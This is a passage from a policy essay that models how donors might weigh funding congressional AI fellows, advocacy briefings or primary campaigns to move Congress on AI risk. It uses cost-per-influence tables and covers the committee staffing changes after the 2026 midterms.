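A record in a state legislature helps predict which new members of Congress will be effective. *Legislative Effectiveness in the American States*, by Peter Bucchianeri, Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman, builds similar scores for legislators in 97 state chambers. It finds that those who were more effective in their state legislature also tended to be more effective once they reached Congress. They may have learned useful skills as state legislators, or they may have been ambitious to begin with. Either way, the record is a useful guide for donors choosing between candidates.

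Volden and Wiseman's earlier work on the House suggests that experience helps more when it comes from a professional legislature, one with long sessions, good pay and plenty of staff. Wiener has the advantage here, because California's legislature works for most of the year, while Colorado's regular session lasts at most 120 days. But he passed his bills with very large Democratic majorities. In Washington, an AI bill will need Republican votes in the Senate, and he has had less practice at winning those.

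The benefit of electing members with technical knowledge is harder to assess. Representative Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, Representative Lieu has a degree in computer science, and both have led major AI bills, which suggests that members tend to work on what they know. However, their American Leadership in AI Act did not reach a markup. Expertise also does not determine a member's politics. Obernolte supported the 2025 moratorium, which many people worried about AI risk opposed. Advocates who help elect an engineer may therefore get a member who understands the argument for a bill but rejects it.

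Committee seats will matter as much as either kind of background. The Energy and Commerce Committee seldom has room for first-term members. Wiener can wait for a place, since he will be hard for a Republican to beat and Pelosi held the House seat for almost 40 years. Rutinel has to defend a closely divided district in 2028 and could lose before he has the seniority to shape a major bill.

### The change of majority

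When the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, Democrats will take over the committee chairs in both chambers. The new chairs will decide which AI bills get a hearing and will be able to compel companies to hand over documents. Representative Greg Casar wants the House majority to make protection from "AI billionaires" a top priority, and Senator Ed Markey has promised technology executives a flood of subpoenas, as Miller and colleagues report.

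The new majority also gets most of the committee staff jobs, by custom about two-thirds of them in the House. If Energy and Commerce divided the 88 staff it had in 2023 this way, the majority would have about 59 and the minority about 29. If Democrats won control, they would have roughly 30 more posts to fill, and Republicans would have to cut about as many. The Senate divides its committee staff more evenly, but a new majority there also gains posts.

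Voters in Colorado who replaced Evans because of prices or the war in Iran also helped decide which experts would advise Congress on AI. A committee could lose a capable Republican specialist for reasons unrelated to that person's work. The incoming chair may also want different skills, since an investigation needs lawyers who can question executives and a licensing bill needs people who know how regulators work.

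Personal offices turn over at the same time. Within a week of the election, Democrats had taken 45 House seats, which means 45 new offices with up to 810 permanent full-time jobs in total. Members who succeed someone from their own party, such as Wiener, will be hiring too. Most of these members have no legislative staff yet, so the weeks around the start of a Congress are an unusually good time for someone with technical knowledge to apply.

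The AI networks did little to bring this about, because they mostly stayed out of the races that decided control of Congress. Republican expertise still matters under the new majority, since Democrats will need some Republican votes to overcome a filibuster or a veto. Those Republicans will want advice from people they trust, but their party's committees are letting specialists go.

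## Comparing placement, education and elections

A donor with $2 million who wants Congress to act on AI risk could pay for about five two-year fellows, fifteen months of briefings by a small advocacy group, or advertising in one congressional primary. Nobody has measured which would achieve the most, but a rough calculation can show what a donor would have to believe to prefer one of them.

### A simple model

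value per dollar = (change in chance × influence × years) ÷ cost

*Change in chance* is how much the money raises the probability that a particular person holds a post or acts differently in it. If a fellow takes a job that an equally good AI specialist would have filled, the placement makes no difference, even if the fellow does good work.

*Influence* is what the change adds in a year, on a scale where a House member who makes AI risk a priority and replaces one with ordinary views scores 1.

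*Years* is how long the effect lasts, and *cost* is everything the donor pays. The result is in "member-years" per $1 million.

| | Two-year fellow | Year of briefings | One primary |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or offices affected (assumed for briefings) | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Change in chance (assumed) | 50 points | 2 points each | 5 points |
| Influence per year (assumed) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Years (assumed, except the fellow's term) | 2 | 1 | 8 |
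| Cost | $400,000 | $1.6 million | $2 million (assumed) |
| Member-years | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Member-years per $1 million | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.20 |

A fellow costs $300,000 for two years on Horizon's standard terms, plus an assumed $100,000 for selection and training. The cost of briefings is the minimum annual budget Green-Lowe gave for the ten-person Center for AI Policy. His group reported three accepted edits to bills in just under two years, so two changed offices a year is a plausible guess. Crowley and colleagues' trial found a larger effect, but only on whether bills used research language.

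The figures for the primary show how expensive an election can be even when the money helps:

$2,000,000 ÷ 0.05 = $40 million per additional member elected

A donor who backed 20 such candidates should expect one extra win, but would probably never know which candidate won because of the support. The primary still comes first in the table because a member has far more influence than an aide and may stay in office for years.

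### Inputs that reverse the ranking

The best option in the table is only about three times as good as the worst. Twofold errors in two inputs would produce a fourfold error, so the ranking could easily change. Each row below changes only one assumption.

| Changed assumption | New result per $1 million | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate's rival would do half as much on AI | Primary: 0.10 | Fellow comes first |
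| The member serves four years instead of eight | Primary: 0.10 | Fellow comes first |
| The money adds three points instead of five | Primary: 0.12 | Fellow narrowly first |
| The fellow has twice the influence | Fellow: 0.25 | Fellow comes first |
| The fellow's office would probably have found a similar expert anyway (25 points) | Fellow: 0.063 | Fellow ties with briefings |
| Seven offices in 100 act on their briefings | Briefings: 0.22 | Briefings narrowly first |

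Changing the cost affects the result less. A senior fellow paid $190,000 a year would cost about $520,000 over two years, which would lower the result only to 0.096.

A donor can check the rival candidate's views before giving. In Bores's race, the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. If Bores would have added only a fifth of a member's influence compared with Lasher, $2 million spent on his primary would have been worth 0.04 member-years per $1 million, less than the briefings.

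The size of the campaign also matters. To match the fellow's 0.125, Public First's $15 million would have had to raise Bores's chance of winning by about 23 percentage points.

The table also doesn't show when each option would start to have an effect. Briefings can begin within weeks, and Horizon expects its next fellows to start by August 2027. Apart from special elections, the next House primaries are in 2028, and their winners will take office in January 2029. Someone who thinks Congress will make its most important decisions on AI before then should give those primaries no weight.

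### Neyman's case for donating to Bores

Eric Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, made a more detailed estimate on the day Bores entered the race. Neyman gave him a 20% chance of winning and a 1.6% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes. He guessed that $300 of advertising would gain one vote, so $300,000 would gain the 1,000 votes needed to reverse such a narrow defeat:

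$300,000 ÷ 1.6 ≈ $190,000 per percentage point

Early money also attracts endorsements and discourages rivals, so Neyman valued a dollar given on launch day at $2.50 given in 2026. He then took off about 10% for the opposing spending that donations might provoke. His resulting estimate was $85,000 per point, or $8.5 million per seat.

This is less than a quarter of the $40 million in the example above, mostly because Neyman's estimate was for donations to the campaign itself. He guessed that super PAC spending was about a quarter as effective, because super PACs can't coordinate with candidates and their money does less to win endorsements. At that rate a point costs $340,000, and $2 million buys about six points.

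Neyman compared the seat with training people for government. He made what he called a wild guess that creating one career in AI governance that would not have happened otherwise costs $500,000 to $1 million, so $8.5 million might create ten. He thought ten such careers would do substantially less good than having Bores in Congress, but maybe more than a tenth as much. One career would then do between 1% and 10% as much good as having Bores in Congress. The table's 5% for a fellow is in that range, though Neyman was comparing whole careers.

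His largest claim was that electing Bores would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by about 1 in 5,000. He got there by multiplying four guesses:

- wise rather than unwise US government decisions would change the risk by 5 percentage points
- Congress accounts for 10% of the importance of those decisions
- Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI
- his possible later jobs, such as a cabinet post, would double his effect

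The arithmetic is right, but the 2% figure is very hard to defend or refute. Neyman supported it by suggesting that Bores might be the only member of Congress to put AI safety first, and that he could steer perhaps $1 billion of a spending bill towards AI safety. By late 2026 several members were leading AI safety bills, so Bores would have stood out less.

Bores's defeat is consistent with a forecast that gave him a 20% chance. The estimate of $300 per vote is more doubtful in hindsight, because Neyman made it before outside groups spent over $40 million on the race. He also admitted he had no good source for it.

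One commenter on the post questioned whether Bores was the right candidate, because he had described safety rules as good for innovation. The commenter worried that he would resist a ban on frontier AI more firmly than an average Democrat would. Another replied that a politician can sincerely want both safety and innovation, since a race between companies may cause a disaster that sets the whole industry back. The disagreement affects the sign of the influence term as well as its size, because for a donor who wants a ban, an expert member who opposes one could be worse than an ordinary member.

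A further reply included a guess that one extra vote in a close general election costs $2,500 in television ads, because most voters have already chosen a party. That is about eight times Neyman's price in the primary, which fits the research on campaigns. But a general election can also change which party controls a committee, and the price per vote doesn't account for that.

### Donations that cost the donor a job

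Political donations are public, so giving to a candidate can hurt the donor's chances of working in government. Neyman advised against donating for a junior policy researcher who had no record of donations and a realistic prospect of a federal job. He estimated a 50% chance that a present or future administration would screen applicants by their donations. Under such an administration, he thought a donation would keep a policy researcher from getting the job 40% of the time.

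He calculates that a policy researcher who gives $7,000 to Bores and similar sums to later candidates would roughly break even if the researcher had a 50% chance of seeking a federal job and would do 2% as much good there as Bores would in Congress.

Commenters on Neyman's post disagreed about how real the danger is. One wrote that nobody looks up donations and that employers forget them quickly. Another called this irresponsible advice and said people working in government had confirmed that the Trump administration was checking for support for Democrats. The first commenter conceded a little but still thought people overestimate their chances of moving into government.

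Neither side offered data. The possible loss from donating is much larger for someone about to apply for a post than for an engineer who plans to stay in industry. A movement that needs both can therefore ask some people to donate and others to apply for staff posts.

### Green-Lowe's case for more advocates

Jason Green-Lowe compared advocacy with research. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, the overview of his essay series, he argues that the field has done most of the abstract research it needs and should move resources to people who talk to politicians. He counted about 200 full-time researchers on US AI governance and 56 advocates.

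Green-Lowe argued that research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are to use it, and that when researchers far outnumber advocates, more would get done if some researchers moved into advocacy. He also listed "orphaned" policies, good ideas that nobody had developed fully or championed in politics.

The comparison with surveyors is persuasive for papers that never reach an office, but not for work that many people can reuse. One well-drafted definition of a reportable incident can serve every office that wants a reporting bill. Researchers also answer aides' questions and testify at hearings, so the two groups are not fully separate. Counting the people in each group doesn't show which would achieve more with additional funding.

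Funders also objected that clumsy advocacy could turn AI safety into a partisan cause, or persuade Congress to pass a flawed law and leave it in place for decades. Green-Lowe replied that basic competence and involving people from both parties can prevent most of the damage, and that waiting for better advocates makes no sense because people learn advocacy by doing it. He failed to raise enough money, and the Center for AI Policy closed.

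If the group's average of six staff cost the same per person as its later team of ten, it spent about $1.8 million in just under two years. That is about $4,500 for each of its 406 meetings and $600,000 for each accepted edit. Both figures somewhat overstate the cost, because the same staff also ran events, wrote papers and endorsed bills.

An addition to an existing team can be much cheaper than the average. Green-Lowe had two lobbyists covering 535 members and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and most of the other staff supported them. Suppose a third lobbyist cost $160,000, the average for the team, and reached another 50 offices that were just as receptive:

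(50 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 1) ÷ $0.16 million ≈ 0.31 member-years per $1 million

That would be a better result than the primary's. The assumption about receptive offices is optimistic, because a sensible team visits the most promising offices first and the remaining ones are probably less receptive. Even so, a donor should ask what an organisation would do with the next $160,000 rather than divide its past results by its budget.

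Green-Lowe also expected Congress to act mainly after a disaster or near miss, when members would look for a plan that someone had already explained to them. The Kill Switch Act fits that expectation, since it followed soon after the Hugging Face breach. If he is right, briefings will seem to achieve nothing in most years but will matter enormously in a few. The model can represent this pattern only as a low average chance.

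### Which money can pay for what

The law may prevent a donor from choosing the option with the highest score. Charities with 501(c)(3) status, which include most foundations, cannot support or oppose candidates. They can pay for education and for fellowships that follow congressional ethics rules.

They can also lobby within limits. A public charity that spends $1.6 million a year and chooses the tax authority's spending test may spend up to $230,000 of it on lobbying. Asking a member of Congress to support a particular bill counts towards that limit. Explaining AI risk to an aide does not, and neither does giving technical advice on a bill if a committee requests it in writing.

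A 501(c)(4) organisation, such as the Center for AI Policy, can lobby without limit, and it can back candidates as long as campaigning is not its main activity. Its donors normally get no tax deduction. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections. An individual may give a candidate's own campaign only $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across a primary and a general election, so a donor who wants to spend $2 million on one race has to use a super PAC or another outside group.

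The tax difference alone can change the ranking. A donor who saves 35 cents in tax on each dollar given to charity can provide $1 million for fellowships at a personal cost of $650,000:

0.125 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.19 member-years per $1 million of the donor's own money

That brings the figure close to the primary's 0.20. The comparison with elections is irrelevant to a foundation, whose choice is between fellows and briefings.

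### Staff and members together

The table scores each option separately, but Kao and Ji's estimates suggest that good staff add more in the offices of active members. If a fellow's influence is 0.10 with a committed member and 0.01 with an indifferent one, spending $400,000 on the fellow yields 0.25 member-years per $1 million in the first office and 0.025 in the second. The choice of office could therefore matter more than the choice between funding a fellow and spending on a primary.

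A donor can also wait for the election result and then pay for a fellow only where a sympathetic candidate has won, while campaign money is spent whether or not the candidate wins. Electing more sympathetic members makes fellows more valuable only if there are too few good offices to host them. There is probably no such shortage in December 2026, since Lieu, Moran, Beyer and several newcomers are already interested.

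### Opposition to visible spending

If the $2 million in the example provokes the other side to spend $1 million that is equally persuasive per dollar, the net gain drops from five points to two and a half. The primary's score then falls to 0.10, below the fellow's.

Neyman had estimated an 80% chance that a technology industry super PAC would oppose Bores regardless of how much he raised, and thought that an extra $1 million on launch day would add five percentage points to that chance. If the donations did prompt the group to oppose him, Neyman expected it to spend about $2 million. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, according to NDTV Profit. Much of that may have been a response to the RAISE Act or to Public First's spending, rather than to small donors.

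An attack can also help its target. When Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November 2025, The Tech Oversight Project (2025) said the attacks would strengthen his reputation on AI safety. The advocacy group supported Bores, so it had a motive to say this, and it offered no polling. Leading the Future did later lose donors because of the attacks.

Provoking an opponent is riskier for people who want a law than for people who want to prevent one, since a bill is easier to block than to pass. Fellowships and briefings attract less attention than a $15 million campaign, but Politico still wrote about Horizon's funding.

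### A sympathetic member without expertise

This office is the best place for a fellow. Before offering a fellow, a funder should ask what the member wants to do on AI in the next year and whether the member sits on a committee that can act on it. If the answers are vague, the funder can offer a few hours of an independent researcher's time instead, which will cost much less than a fellow and show whether the office uses the help. If the member is about to lead a bill, the office needs someone full-time, preferably for two years.

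Campaign money adds little here if the seat is safe. If the seat is competitive, as Rutinel's is, supporters may reasonably want to help defend it in 2028. By then they will know what the member has done in office.

### An expert aide with an indifferent member

The aide already understands the problem, so more briefings would be wasted. The member needs a reason to care, such as a local employer hit by an AI-enabled cyberattack, or constituents who ask about AI at public meetings. The aide will know which reason would work. Advocates can then ask for something small and public, such as a question at a hearing, and allow a few months for an answer.

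If nothing happens, the aide should look for another job in Congress. Kao and Ji found that aides take their contributions with them when they move, and an office that wants to work on AI will get more from the same person. Trying to replace the member makes sense only if a strong challenger is already running, because each seat costs a lot to contest and the winner wouldn't take office until January 2029.

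### A committee about to change hands

Speed matters more than money here. The National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) predicts that members will informally settle many questions of committee leadership and membership within about ten weeks of the vote. The Rio Times' *Who Gets the Gavels in the New Congress* (2026) notes that House Democrats elected their committee leaders in mid-December after the last election.

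When the likely chair is clear, advocates do not have to wait for the formal vote. Frank Pallone is in line to lead the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Holland & Knight's *The Table Is Set* (2026), and Maria Cantwell is expected to lead Senate Commerce. When members are competing for the post, as on the House Financial Services Committee, it is safer to contact the permanent minority staff, many of whom may stay on under the winner.

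The most useful thing to offer is a short list of people who could take a paid committee job in January. Because the committee pays their salaries, this can be very cheap. Suppose $50,000 of recruiting and training raises by 20 points the chance that a two-year post goes to someone with technical knowledge, and that this person has an influence of 0.10. All of these figures are assumptions:

(0.20 × 0.10 × 2) ÷ $0.05 million = 0.8 member-years per $1 million

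That is four times the primary's score, and the opportunity comes only when a committee is hiring. Candidates should suit the committee's first tasks. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts hearings and document demands before legislation, and reports that House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Committee staff will have to read any reports and notice what a company left out.

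Democrats will still need Republican votes, so the outgoing majority's specialists also deserve attention in the same weeks. Helping one of these aides find a job in a Republican office could keep someone who already knows the bills in the negotiations.
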